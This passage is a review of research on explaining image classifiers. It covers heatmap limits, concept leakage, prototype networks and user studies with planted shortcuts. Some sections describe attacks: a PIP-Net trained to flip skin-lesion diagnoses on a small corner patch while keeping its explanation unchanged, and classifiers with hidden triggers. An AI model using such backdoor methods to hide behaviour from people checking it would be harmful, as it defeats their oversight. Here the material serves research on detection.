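Models A, B and C have the same attribution, but lightening the watermark leaves A's score unchanged, raises B's and lowers C's. Model D has an attribution of zero, although its score responds to the watermark as strongly as B's. The example extends by linearity to images with many features, because a model can be a sum of such curves.

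The theorem concerns guarantees, and attributions may work better on a particular trained network than in the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied average cases. For one very simple family of curves, they proved that the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction of change more than a quarter of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of three collections of small images and used attributions to predict the effect of changing single pixels. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing, as did plain gradients and LIME, which the theorem does not cover. Single pixels are a severe test, since people read heatmaps by region. The theorem extends to groups of features, but these experiments did not measure how well heatmaps work for whole regions.

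Heatmaps still have several uses. If the model is a plain weighted sum of its inputs, all these methods recover its behaviour. Gradients correctly show whether the score is sensitive to a sufficiently small change. A heatmap can also suggest what to test, as long as the conclusion comes from the test. If it highlights the snow behind a husky that the model labelled "wolf", an engineer can replace the snow with grass and see whether the label disappears. Wong and colleagues ran a similar test by editing chain-link fences into photographs.

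Bilodeau and colleagues prove that repeated testing of this kind works if the model's output cannot change too abruptly. In their example, a watermark occupies ten pixels. About 20,000 runs of the model are enough to detect a dependence on those pixels over 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

Leakage is information that a concept score can carry beyond its name. Savannah sparrows and song sparrows both have striped chests, but suppose a model usually scores "striped chest" at 0.91 for one species and 0.97 for the other. A person would read both scores as "striped chest present", while the model's final step would use the difference to tell the species apart.

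Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives the usual formal definition. Leakage about the class is present if

*I*(*Ĉ*; *Y*) > *I*(*C*; *Y*)

Here *Ĉ* is the model's representation of a concept, *C* is the concept's true value, and *Y* is the class. *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A concept's score can also leak information about a different concept. For example, the score for "striped chest" might partly encode beak shape.

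In an extreme case from *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), a model had to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even using only the concepts "4" and "5", on data that contained no 4s or 5s. The true concept values were therefore always "no" and could not help. The model's graded scores still predicted the answer better than yes-or-no values did. According to the paper, rounding every score to 0 or 1 may not remove this leakage.

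A low leakage measurement doesn't prove that a model uses its concepts either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared several types of concept model, and the one with almost no measured leakage predicted the class from the image instead of from its concepts.

### The 2026 audit of the bird data

Most research on concept models relies on CUB, the collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species that Koh and colleagues used. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) tested how accurately a model could identify species from the concepts alone. They trained classifiers on the concept values that human annotators had recorded for each photograph. The best classifier was correct 37.5% of the time, while published concept models exceed 70% accuracy.

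The annotations limit what this comparison can prove. A single crowd worker labelled each photograph, sometimes incorrectly, and a yes-or-no label leaves out details that a graded score could legitimately express, such as how curved a beak is. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treated 37% as a reference point rather than an upper limit, and then looked for the source of the extra accuracy.

Some models also use information outside the concept scores they display. A concept embedding model keeps a list of numbers for each concept as well as the score it displays. The one in the audit named the species correctly 76.9% of the time, but a simple classifier given only the displayed scores reached 69.7%. For an ordinary concept bottleneck model, the figures were 72.6% and 69.0%, so most of the information about the species was in the scores.

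To find out where the extra information in the concept scores came from, Saralajew and colleagues restricted each score to a single image patch 33 pixels wide. The species accuracy obtainable from the scores fell from 72% to 43%, close to the reference of 37%, while concept accuracy fell only from 95.8% to 90.4%. Most of the extra information had therefore come from outside any one patch. The restriction required a different network, which may have changed other things too, so the drop does not measure the effect of patch size exactly.

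The labels encourage this behaviour. Koh and colleagues' majority-vote labels match the labels for individual photographs only about 82% of the time, so a detector that reported only what was visible would score about 82% against the majority-vote labels. A model can reach concept accuracies near 95% only by inferring invisible properties from signs of the species.

Even scores restricted to one patch often came from the wrong part of the bird. When the researchers trained on majority labels, the patch behind a concept score lay near the correct part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The head identifies the species well, so the model also used it as evidence for concepts about the wings, body and tail. Training on labels for individual photographs changed these figures to 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts.

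In another test, researchers blurred the part of the bird that a concept named. In the concept embedding model, this lowered the concept score by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly more than blurring a random region did. The predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases, so the blurring affected the prediction without much affecting the concept score shown as a reason for it.

These results weaken the tracing procedure described for the Savannah sparrow, in which a person concluded from a striped-chest score of 0.1 that the model had failed to detect the chest. If the score mostly reflects the head, the fault may lie in how the network processed the head, and photographs of badly lit chests would not reveal it. Raising the score to 1 may still correct the label. But the final step learned to treat that score as evidence of a species, so the correction gives the model more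 information than the person meant to give about the chest. Saralajew and colleagues tested only whether the scores rest on the evidence a person would check, not the effect of corrections.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that leakage can also be benign, because lists of concepts are almost never complete and a model confined to an incomplete list will be inaccurate. For example, a model without the concept "scales" may be unable to recognise reptiles. Leakage is benign in this sense if the model remains accurate and correcting its concepts still improves its predictions. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) sets out two conditions for models that add a block of unnamed features to the named concepts. The unnamed block should contain whatever the image reveals about the class beyond the concepts, and all information about a named concept should stay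 in that concept's own score.

A model that met both conditions could be safe to correct but still hard to debug, because an error that began in the unnamed block could not be traced to a named concept. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model with an incomplete list of concepts can fully explain its predictions, whether or not it leaks. Leakage can still make debugging harder, because a leaky model's concept scores may not account for its answer. When a model without leakage misclassifies a reptile, its scores do account for the answer, so a person can trace the error to the missing concept.

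### Prototypes and the meaning of similarity

A person shown a prototype beside the patch that matched it will assume that the two are visibly similar. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption in both directions on ProtoPNet, using the CUB bird images.

"This Looks Like That... Does It?" first tests whether ProtoPNet treats image patches as similar when people do not. The experiment began with a photograph in which the model had matched a bird's head to a stored example of a head. The researchers then calculated a change to the pixels, too faint to notice, that would move the match elsewhere. After the change, the model matched the stored head to the bird's stomach with an even higher similarity score. It still named the right species, so checking its accuracy would not have revealed the wrong match. Calculating the change required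 full knowledge of the network, and such a change would not occur by chance.

Hoffmann and colleagues' other experiment is closer to ordinary practice. They applied strong JPEG compression, which leaves faint traces in a picture, to all the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species. This could happen by accident if the photographs came from different sources. They then showed the trained model compressed and uncompressed versions of the same test photograph. The two versions look alike to a person, but without compression the similarity scores dropped sharply and accuracy fell. The model had learned to use compression as a shortcut, yet its explanation still showed one piece of a bird beside another, with no sign that compression mattered.

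Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, went further and replaced the stored pictures in ProtoViT, a more recent prototype network. Like other prototype networks, ProtoViT stores each prototype as a list of numbers and illustrates it with the training patch that has the closest list. They took a trained bird classifier, searched car photographs for the patches whose numbers were closest to each prototype, and replaced the prototypes with those patches. They then adjusted the final layer to make up for the small differences.

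The classifier still recognised birds, but its explanations now cited car parts. One photograph of a least auklet, a small seabird, received that label mainly because the bird's eye resembled a headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4. Accuracy depended on the underlying network:

| Underlying network | Accuracy with bird prototypes | Accuracy with car prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.7% |
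| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 83.6% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 77.8% |

These explanations are faithful only in the narrow sense that the altered model does compare the eye with the headlight. Like any prototype, they do not show what the comparison is based on, but when the stored patch shows a bird's eye, the explanation looks sensible and people don't question it. Baniecki and Biecek call this visual confirmation bias. Their result shows that high accuracy and a convincing pair of pictures are weak evidence that the original bird prototypes were right, though it does not show that they were wrong.

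They also attacked PIP-Net, a prototype network whose design rules out this kind of substitution. They trained the network to change its diagnosis of a skin lesion whenever a small patch appeared in a corner of the image, while keeping its explanation close to the one for the unaltered image. The diagnosis changed in 82% to 91% of cases, depending on the underlying network. A doctor reading the explanation would be unlikely to notice the patch that caused the change.

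Builders of prototype networks have proposed several remedies, and some of them predate these attacks. Hoffmann and colleagues found that training on deliberately altered images made ProtoPNet's matches more robust but lowered its accuracy. Elhadri and colleagues describe others in their survey of 53 papers:

- PIP-Net learns its prototypes from pairs of altered copies of the same image, so that patches with similar numbers are more likely to look alike to people.
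- Some models illustrate each prototype with several patches instead of one, so that a person can look for what they share.
- LucidPPN shows separately how much colour contributed to a match.
- Other methods let people reject prototypes that show background, or use their ratings to select and retrain prototypes.

Each of these approaches solves only part of the problem. A person shown several patches still has to guess what they have in common, and LucidPPN leaves shape and texture unexplained. Human feedback works only if people can tell what a prototype represents. The survey lists the mismatch between human and computed similarity as an unsolved problem, and human ratings in HIVE confirm that it occurs even without deliberate attacks.

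Baniecki and Biecek regard concept bottleneck models as harder to fool in these ways because anyone can compare a named concept with the picture. The CUB audit shows the limits of this check. A person can notice when a model gives "striped chest" a high score for a bird without one, but if the chest is striped, the comparison can't reveal whether the score came from the bird's head instead.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

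Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use models that are interpretable from the start. One reason Rudin gives, discussed earlier, is that a post hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere. Another is that an engineer using one has to troubleshoot two models, the original and the one that explains it. Rudin also rejects the belief that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Interpretable results helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did.

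*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the resulting policy that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects people's lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is about as accurate.

Research on heatmaps supports the distrust of post hoc explanations. Bilodeau and colleagues go further, showing that some popular methods can fail to describe the model's behaviour even around the image being explained. However, Grad-CAM passed the randomisation tests, and an engineer who treats a heatmap as a suggestion and tests it by editing the image does not need every heatmap to be right.

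The claim that interpretable models provide their own faithful explanations is less true of image models. It holds for the final calculation, where concept scores or similarities determine the class, but not for the large network that produces those numbers. Saralajew and colleagues found signs of the species in that network, and Hoffmann and colleagues found compression. Rudin allows for a spectrum from fully transparent models to lightly constrained ones, and image models of this kind belong nearer the lightly constrained end. In the grid project, by contrast, the inputs were already meaningful, such as the age of a cable, so there was no hidden network between the data and the explanation.

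The claim about accuracy has the same problem. Concept models on CUB come close to ordinary networks partly because their scores contain information that their names don't describe. When Saralajew and colleagues blocked the main routes for that information, accuracy fell to 43%. CUB is only one collection of photographs, with noisy labels, and better concepts might recover much of the loss. Still, the result makes the proposed policy hard to apply to images, because the gap between the interpretable model and the black box is small if the leaky model counts as interpretable but large if each score must measure what its name describes.

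Interpretable designs have an advantage for debugging, even when their explanations are wrong. If an explanation names "striped chest", blurring the chest should lower the score, so an engineer can test the explanation before relying on it. A prototype has no name, so the engineer must first guess which property of the patch to alter.

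## Experiments with faults planted in the model

If someone concludes from a heatmap that a classifier relies on snow, an experimenter usually can't check whether that is right, because nobody has a full list of what an ordinary network relies on. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025), which presents a tool for finding shortcuts, notes that such records are rarely available at scale. Researchers get around this by planting the fault themselves. They might paste a hospital tag onto every X-ray of one class and train a network on the altered images. They can also train a second network on the originals for comparison.

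A network may ignore a planted signal, so researchers also have to check that it learned the shortcut. They can do this without an explanation method, by changing the signal and counting how often the prediction changes.

### Three classes of fault

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted examples of three kinds of fault and compared the heatmaps that various explanation methods produced. Faults in the training data include shortcuts and wrong labels. Faults in the model include programming mistakes that reset weights to random numbers. Faults at test time arise when the network receives pictures unlike those it was trained on.

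To plant a shortcut, Adebayo and colleagues placed every bird in the training pictures against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The trained network distinguished empty skies from empty forests with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds. The heatmaps showed that it relied on them. The researchers compared each heatmap with a reference picture, using an index of visual similarity that is near 0 for unrelated pictures and 1 for identical ones. Their main reference marked the parts of the background that the heatmap method highlighted when the animal was absent. Against this reference, 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98. Against a simpler reference that marked all of the background and none of the animal, 13 of the methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 and the other two scored below 0.1. The simpler reference is strict, since a network may need only part of a sky to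 recognise it.

Heatmaps did not expose wrong labels. The researchers swapped the labels of 10% of the training pictures, then compared heatmaps of the same picture from two networks, one trained with the right label for it and one with the wrong label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method. This makes sense because a heatmap shows where the evidence lies, and a network that has memorised a dog as a "bird" may still be relying on the part of the picture that shows the dog. Influence functions, which point to training examples, looked more promising in a small trial. When the researchers ranked the training pictures by influence, they had to check an average of 11% of them to find the mislabelled ones.

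Heatmaps also did little to reveal some test-time faults. A network trained on ImageNet photographs has no class for many of the small clothing pictures in Fashion-MNIST. Its heatmaps for these pictures could still look like those of a network trained on the clothing. For most heatmap methods, the two networks' pixel rankings were almost unrelated, but a person comparing the heatmaps by eye would miss that difference.

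### What 54 testers relied on

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people, most of whom had experience with machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw photographs of four breeds at a time, each with the predicted breed and a heatmap. They rated whether the model was ready for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

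One model was sound. A second had been trained on completely random labels, and a third had its final layer reset to random numbers. In a fourth test, the sound model was tested on dog breeds it had never learned. The last model had learned a shortcut, because each breed in its training pictures had its own background, such as snow for the Great Pyrenees.

The testers firmly rejected the model trained on random labels, with median ratings of 1 or 2, and also rejected the reset model and the one facing unfamiliar breeds. They mostly cited the models' wrong predictions as their reason, not the heatmaps. Anyone who knows what a pug looks like can spot a mislabeled one without an explanation. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that people might use heatmaps more in a task they know nothing about.

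The shortcut model is the more informative case, because the testers saw dogs on the same backgrounds as in training, where the shortcut leads to the right breed. The predictions therefore gave little away. The ratings depended on the type of heatmap:

| Heatmap method | Sound model, average rating | Shortcut model, average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.8 | 2.0 |
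| Integrated Gradients | 2.8 | 3.1 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient heatmaps of many slightly noisy copies of a picture. Adebayo and colleagues stress that some testers still recommended the shortcut model and that the group did not reject it as clearly as the other faulty models. But with two of the three methods, testers rated the shortcut model at least one and a half points lower on average than the sound one, and most said the heatmap had not highlighted the part of the picture they expected. With the third method, Integrated Gradients, testers rated the shortcut model slightly above the sound one.

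These differences suggest that some heatmaps can expose a background shortcut to people who see it in every picture. The evidence is limited because the study compared heatmaps only with each other, not with plain predictions. A dog pasted onto a sand dune may look suspicious even without a heatmap.

### Shortcuts that nobody has mentioned

An engineer who receives a finished model rarely knows which shortcut to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) study this problem in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Their example is an engineer who has to approve a model for grading knee arthritis but does not know that it relies on a hospital tag in the X-rays. For their tests, they planted a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes and a slight blur of the background as shortcuts. Each shortcut was tied to a single class. In X-rays of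 children's hands, for example, the tag appeared only in the "pre-puberty" class. They repeated the tests on knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

To check that a network had learned a shortcut, they calculated its spurious score:

spurious score = P(the network predicts class *j* after the signal is added, given that it did not predict *j* before)

Here *j* is the class that goes with the signal. Suppose a network assigns 200 untagged X-rays to classes other than "pre-puberty". If adding the tag to all of them makes the network label 180 of them "pre-puberty", its score is 180/200 = 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a network faulty if it scored above 0.85 and sound if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class.

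They then compared heatmaps in three ways. The *known signals* measure compares the faulty network's heatmap of a tagged picture with an ideal heatmap that marks only the tag, so high similarity is good. The *unknown signals* measure compares the faulty and sound networks' heatmaps of an untagged picture. High similarity is bad here because it means the faulty network looks normal. The *false alarms* measure makes the same comparison on a tagged picture. High similarity is again bad, because the sound network then appears to rely on the tag too.

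On the known-signal measure, three gradient-based methods scored 0.65 to 0.67 for the tag on hand X-rays, and Guided Backprop scored 0.81. All four scored between 0.13 and 0.21 for the blur. Heatmaps can therefore confirm a visible shortcut but not a faint one that covers a wide area.

False alarms were common. When Adebayo and colleagues showed pictures with a tag to a dog classifier with no planted fault, its heatmaps scored 0.73 to 0.81 for similarity to the ideal heatmap for a network that relied on the tag. Guided Backprop, the method that was best at finding the tag, was also the most prone to false alarms. This fits the earlier finding that its heatmaps resemble the output of an edge detector, since a tag has sharp edges whether or not the network uses it.

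Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps of untagged pictures do not reveal the fault, but their result for unknown signals is less clear. On hand X-rays, the heatmaps from the three gradient methods differed between the faulty and the sound network, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on the paper's scale. A viewer still might not notice anything wrong, because engineers don't normally have a sound version of the model for comparison, and two sound networks might differ just as much.

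The other two types of explanation more obviously needed prior knowledge. One was TCAV, a method for testing named concepts. The user collects pictures that show a concept, such as hospital tags, and fits a simple classifier that separates the network's internal numbers for those pictures from its numbers for other pictures. The classifier gives a direction in those numbers that represents "tag". TCAV then measures whether a small step in that direction raises the score of a class. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, with few false alarms, but it missed the blur. When they tested only medically relevant concepts, such as the wrist, the faulty network's results looked like a sound network's.

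A related method cuts pictures into segments and proposes concepts automatically, so it might find a shortcut nobody has thought of. But in the researchers' trial, it isolated the tag in only 25% of the pictures and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

The last type of explanation ranked training pictures by their influence on a prediction. If the test picture contained a tag, tagged pictures filled the top of the ranking. The ranking could mislead when the test picture had no tag. Researchers often treat it as a good sign when the most influential pictures belong to the same class as the test picture, but the share of such pictures rose when the network relied on a shortcut.

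A signal can be "unknown" here because the engineer does not suspect the tag or because the pictures do not contain it. The measure for unknown signals combines these two difficulties, since it uses only untagged pictures. An engineer who looked through the "pre-puberty" pictures in the contaminated training data would see a tag in all of them, along with heatmaps that mark it, but an engineer at another hospital whose X-rays have no tags would see neither.

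Once somebody suspects the tag, they can add it to other X-rays and calculate the spurious score. This tests whether the model relies on the tag more directly than any heatmap does. An explanation can help by leading people to suspect the tag in the first place, but the methods were weakest at this.

### What 200 participants recommended

Adebayo and colleagues studied how people would use these explanations by asking 200 participants to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine learning model before. One of the two groups learned in advance that the model might rely on certain shortcuts. Participants saw the predictions alone or with one type of explanation, then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, again from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

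| What participants saw | Sound model, uninformed | Faulty model, uninformed | Sound model, informed | Faulty model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept tests (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective for uninformed participants, because none led them to reject the faulty model. That is right if success means rejection, but the explanations did make participants more cautious. Those who saw only predictions rated the model 4, and those who saw any of the explanations rated it 3, a statistically significant difference. A rating of 3 could lead a company either to investigate the model or to release it.

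This caution is useful only if people feel it less about sound models. Training examples also lowered uninformed participants' median rating of the sound model from 4 to 3, so they made participants more doubtful in general without helping them tell the two models apart. With heatmaps or concept tests, the sound model's median stayed at 4, and uninformed participants rated it one point higher than the faulty model.

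Warning participants about shortcuts also lowered the median rating of the sound model, from 4 to 3, among people who saw either predictions alone or concept tests. Among those who saw heatmaps, the warning changed neither model's median, and the faulty model stayed one point below the sound one. Of the warned participants, only those who saw concept tests gave the faulty model a median of 2, which was also one point below their median for the sound model.

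Informed participants who saw only predictions rated the faulty model above the sound one, which has no obvious explanation. This is a reason not to read too much into any single one-point difference, since a few changed answers on a five-point scale can move a median by that much. Ratings with equal medians can also have different averages. The paper marks uninformed ratings of the sound model as significantly affected by heatmaps and concept tests, although their medians are the same as with predictions only.

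The rating question also tests only indirectly whether people found the fault. *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) reports that participants in pilot studies called a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. Some of Adebayo and colleagues' participants may also have noticed the shortcut and recommended the model anyway, perhaps because its predictions were right.

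### Information that people do not see

The participants may have struggled because the explanations contain no trace of an unknown shortcut, or because they contain traces that people cannot recognize. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) tried to distinguish between these possibilities by replacing the person with a second machine learning model, called the detector here.

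For each planted shortcut (a small square, a stripe or random noise over the whole picture), researchers trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks to recognise simple computer-drawn shapes. A detector learned from the explanations of 70 faulty and 70 sound networks, then classified each of the remaining 60 networks as faulty or sound from one explanation at a time. The detector's accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, and 50% is no better than guessing.

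The detector did better than guessing with every type of explanation. On one collection of shapes, it was right 72% to 83% of the time with heatmaps from Integrated Gradients, depending on the shortcut, and 80% to 89% of the time with influential training examples. On the other collection, it was right at least 98% of the time with heatmaps, even for pictures that didn't contain the shortcut and belonged to classes unconnected with it. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those heatmaps that a person could use. Automatically extracted concepts gave the lowest scores in most of the tests, between 57% and 74%.

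Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the measures from the earlier study. Heatmaps they made from pure noise, which cannot contain any information about a network, scored 0.97 on the known-signal measure, compared with 1.00 for ideal heatmaps. When given the noise heatmaps, the detector did no better than guessing, as it should. The new score can also be used to compare types of explanation, whereas the old measures used a different scale for each type.

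The results show that some explanations carry traces of a shortcut that is absent from the picture, but not that anyone could use those traces to find an unknown fault. The detector learned from dozens of networks with the same shortcut it had to detect, and an engineer who had 70 examples of that fault would already know about it. A harder test would be to train the detector on networks that relied on squares and stripes and see whether it recognised one that relied on noise. The accuracy figures also come from networks trained on simple shapes, which vary much less than real photographs.

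With heatmaps from Integrated Gradients, the detector was almost perfectly accurate on one collection, while the 54 testers could not tell a shortcut model from a sound one. The tasks and networks were too different for a direct comparison, but heatmaps can evidently contain information that the people who need it cannot see.

### Explanations compared with sorted pictures

Sixt and colleagues asked whether explanations help people more than looking at many pictures with the model's predictions. They drew two kinds of imaginary animal out of blocks rather than use dogs or birds, because participants who know the real animals may judge by their own knowledge. A "Peeky" has legs that point inwards, and a "Stretchy" has legs that point outwards. The animals' colour, posture and block roundness also vary, as does the background.

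The researchers made Stretchies more likely to be red and Peekies more likely to be blue in pictures where the position of the legs was ambiguous, so a network could gain accuracy by learning colour as a shortcut. They also made round blocks more common among Stretchies and cubes more common among Peekies, but only in pictures where the position of the legs was clear, so block shape gave the network no extra information about the ambiguous pictures.

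They then changed one attribute at a time to find out what the trained network used. Changing the legs reversed 41.7% of its predictions, the colour 7.1%, and the block shape 3.9%. Changing the background also reversed 2.6%, but in no consistent direction, so the researchers counted it as irrelevant. Even with a planted fault, whether a network uses an attribute can be a matter of degree.

The 240 participants in the main study watched training videos and then saw one of three displays. The first was a grid of 50 pictures in five columns, ranging from those the network was very certain were Peekies to those it was very certain were Stretchies. The second showed counterfactual images, which are pictures altered to show what would change the prediction. Each row showed one animal gradually turning from one class into the other. The third showed groups of pictures with highlighted regions, which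 represented concepts that a program had found inside the network. Participants judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network. Sixt and colleagues excluded 48 people whose written reasons showed that they had copied answers or misunderstood the task, leaving 192.

| Attribute | Relevant to the network? | Right answers with sorted pictures | With counterfactual images | With concepts |
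|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | Yes | 86% | 100% | 46% |
| Colour | Yes | 59% | 82% | 32% |
| Block shape | Yes | 93% | 90% | 32% |
| Background | No | 96% | 79% | 19% |
| Posture | No | 70% | 71% | 32% |
| All five | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

Overall, counterfactual images were not significantly better than sorted pictures, but they did help people find the colour shortcut, which was the hardest to see in the sorted pictures. The share who found it rose from 59% with sorted pictures to 82% with counterfactual images. The share who wrongly blamed the background also rose, from 4% to 21%. The background changed slightly in the altered images, about a tenth as much as the colour, and some participants who noticed this took it for a cause. This might be a good trade-off for an engineer who can test each suspicion, since one extra test would rule out a false cause but a missed shortcut would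 stay in the model.

The concept display lowered participants' accuracy to 32%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Four out of five wrongly said that the background mattered. Many expected the program to highlight a relevant feature completely and every time, but it often highlighted the whole animal. Highlighting the whole animal cannot show whether its colour, shape or posture matters, because all three occupy the same pixels. The concepts were also only weakly related to the network's output. This result is therefore weak evidence about TCAV, where a person chooses and names the concept to test.

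*Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis whose experiments include a biased classifier of huskies and wolves, reports a similar harm. Participants who saw uninformative explanations were worse at predicting the classifier's decisions than participants who saw no explanations.

Sixt and colleagues arranged the pictures by the network's certainty and named the five attributes that participants should consider. This help may explain why sorted pictures seem to have worked much better than the plain predictions in Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 study, where uninformed participants gave the sound and the faulty model the same rating. Checking listed attributes is easier than thinking of them. The list included colour, so even the 59% who found that shortcut had help that an engineer looking for an unknown fault would lack.

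### Hidden triggers

A shortcut in the training data usually appears in the test pictures too, but some faults appear only when a network is given something unusual, so a normal test set cannot reveal them. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 such faults in an ImageNet classifier. Each had a trigger that made the network output an unrelated class. Four triggers were small pasted pictures, such as a smiley face that produced "bullfrog" 96% of the time. Four were visual styles that covered the whole image, such as the texture of jellybeans. The last four were everyday objects, such as a fork, which produced "cicada" 31% of the time.

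The researchers first tested 16 heatmap methods on pictures that contained a pasted trigger. Most struggled to mark the trigger better than a simple edge detector did. The researchers then tested methods that need no such pictures and instead generate or search for images that push the network towards a chosen class. If the planted fault makes the network label pictures of forks as "cicada", for example, an image made for "cicada" might contain the shape of a fork.

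A total of 1,000 people looked at the resulting images and tried to pick each trigger from eight options. With the best method, they were right 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. No method helped them identify the visual styles. As in the study of imaginary animals, participants chose from a list that included the right answer.

A follow-up competition removed the list for part of the task. In *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024), five teams of researchers tried to identify four secret triggers (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant) by any means they liked. Two teams found all four, two found three, and one found only the spoon. This is the strongest result here in favour of explanation tools, because specialists used them to find faults that nobody had described to them.

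The teams had advantages that an engineer debugging an ordinary model lacks. They knew that the faults existed, which wrong class each one produced, and that each trigger was an object. Both teams that found all four triggers also used methods that compared the faulty network with one that had no planted triggers. One of these methods, TextCAVs, lists the words to which a class is more sensitive in the faulty network than in the clean one. An engineer can sometimes make the same comparison using a public model trained on similar data, but that model may have learned the same shortcut.

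Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. Casper and colleagues warn that planting tends to create an unusually strong link between the trigger and the answer. A hospital tag that appears on every picture of one class and on no others also creates such a link. A tag on 60% of those pictures might affect fewer predictions and show up less clearly in the explanations. It is therefore worrying when a method fails to find a planted fault, but a method that succeeds may still miss natural ones.

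### Planted faults and shortcut finders in 2025 and 2026

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) planted shortcuts to test a different use of explanations. Some engineers train networks with an extra penalty whenever the heatmap highlights areas outside the object, hoping this will make the network rely on the object. The researchers placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background that went with the class, or a colour tint over the whole picture. They then tested the networks on pictures where the shortcut no longer matched the class.

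Training the heatmaps increased the share of importance that fell on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training the network on pictures with everything except the clothing masked out, without training the heatmaps, raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. This method worked best for the square and for backgrounds closely tied to the class, and less well for the tint, because a mask cannot separate the tint from the clothing.

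An engineer who judged the first kind of training by its heatmaps would overestimate how much the network had changed. In the 2020 study, participants became suspicious when the heatmap did not highlight the part they expected. Training that moves the heatmap onto the object removes that warning sign but may leave much of the shortcut in place.

The tint also fits a pattern from the earlier experiments. Explanations that point to a region work best when the fault occupies a distinct region of the image. Heatmaps did not reveal the blurred background, no tool helped people identify the visual styles, and participants given concepts could not separate an animal's colour from its shape.

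Other recent methods try to find shortcuts automatically, so that nobody has to suspect a particular one first. Chen and colleagues, for example, search for concepts that a class prediction depends on but that seldom appear with the class. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes an AI agent that writes hypotheses about a classifier's biases, tests them experimentally and revises its list. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) sorts pictures into groups that share a pattern of shortcut use, and some small groups contain a large proportion of all test errors. An engineer could start with those groups instead of a random sample.

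These tools address the main weakness that the experiments of 2020 to 2022 exposed, but a person still has to judge whether what the tools find is a fault. *DEXTER* (2025) generates pictures and written reports about what a classifier has learned. In its user study, 100 participants judged how well the pictures matched the regions the classifier attended to, not whether the classifier was faulty. For the class "dog sled", none of the five most important features of one network included a sled. That gives a reader good reason to be suspicious and to test the network on sleds without dogs or snow.

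## Experiments on understanding and predicting a model's errors

An engineer who finds one wrong prediction usually wants to know what other mistakes to expect. If an explanation has taught them how a classifier goes wrong, they should be able to predict which pictures it will get wrong, or which wrong label it will give a picture. Most experiments on this ability use the ordinary errors of trained networks instead of planted faults, so the researchers know what the model answered but often don't know why.

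### Guessing the wrong label

Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, showed workers on Mechanical Turk photographs that an ImageNet classifier had misclassified. The workers saw the correct label and guessed which of five other labels the classifier had given. The researchers drew the remaining four at random from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so blind guessing would be right 20% of the time. Some workers also saw five heatmaps of the photograph: one from Grad-CAM, one from SmoothGrad, and three from a method that looks for a small part of the image (20%, 40% or 50% of it) that is enough to keep the classifier's output stable.

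Workers who saw the heatmaps guessed less accurately. In the first experiment, accuracy was 81% without heatmaps and 73% with them. That comparison was loosely controlled, because the two conditions used different photographs and 36 of the 45 workers took part in both. In the second experiment, Shen and Huang used the same 200 new photographs in both conditions, and no worker took part in both. Accuracy was 73% without heatmaps and 63% with them.

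Shen and Huang also sorted the errors by their probable cause, judging from the pictures.

| Probable cause of the error | Experiment 1, no heatmaps | Experiment 1, heatmaps | Experiment 2, no heatmaps | Experiment 2, heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model used only part of the object | 76% | 77% | 52% | 57% |
| The model named another object in the picture | 77% | 83% | 71% | 74% |
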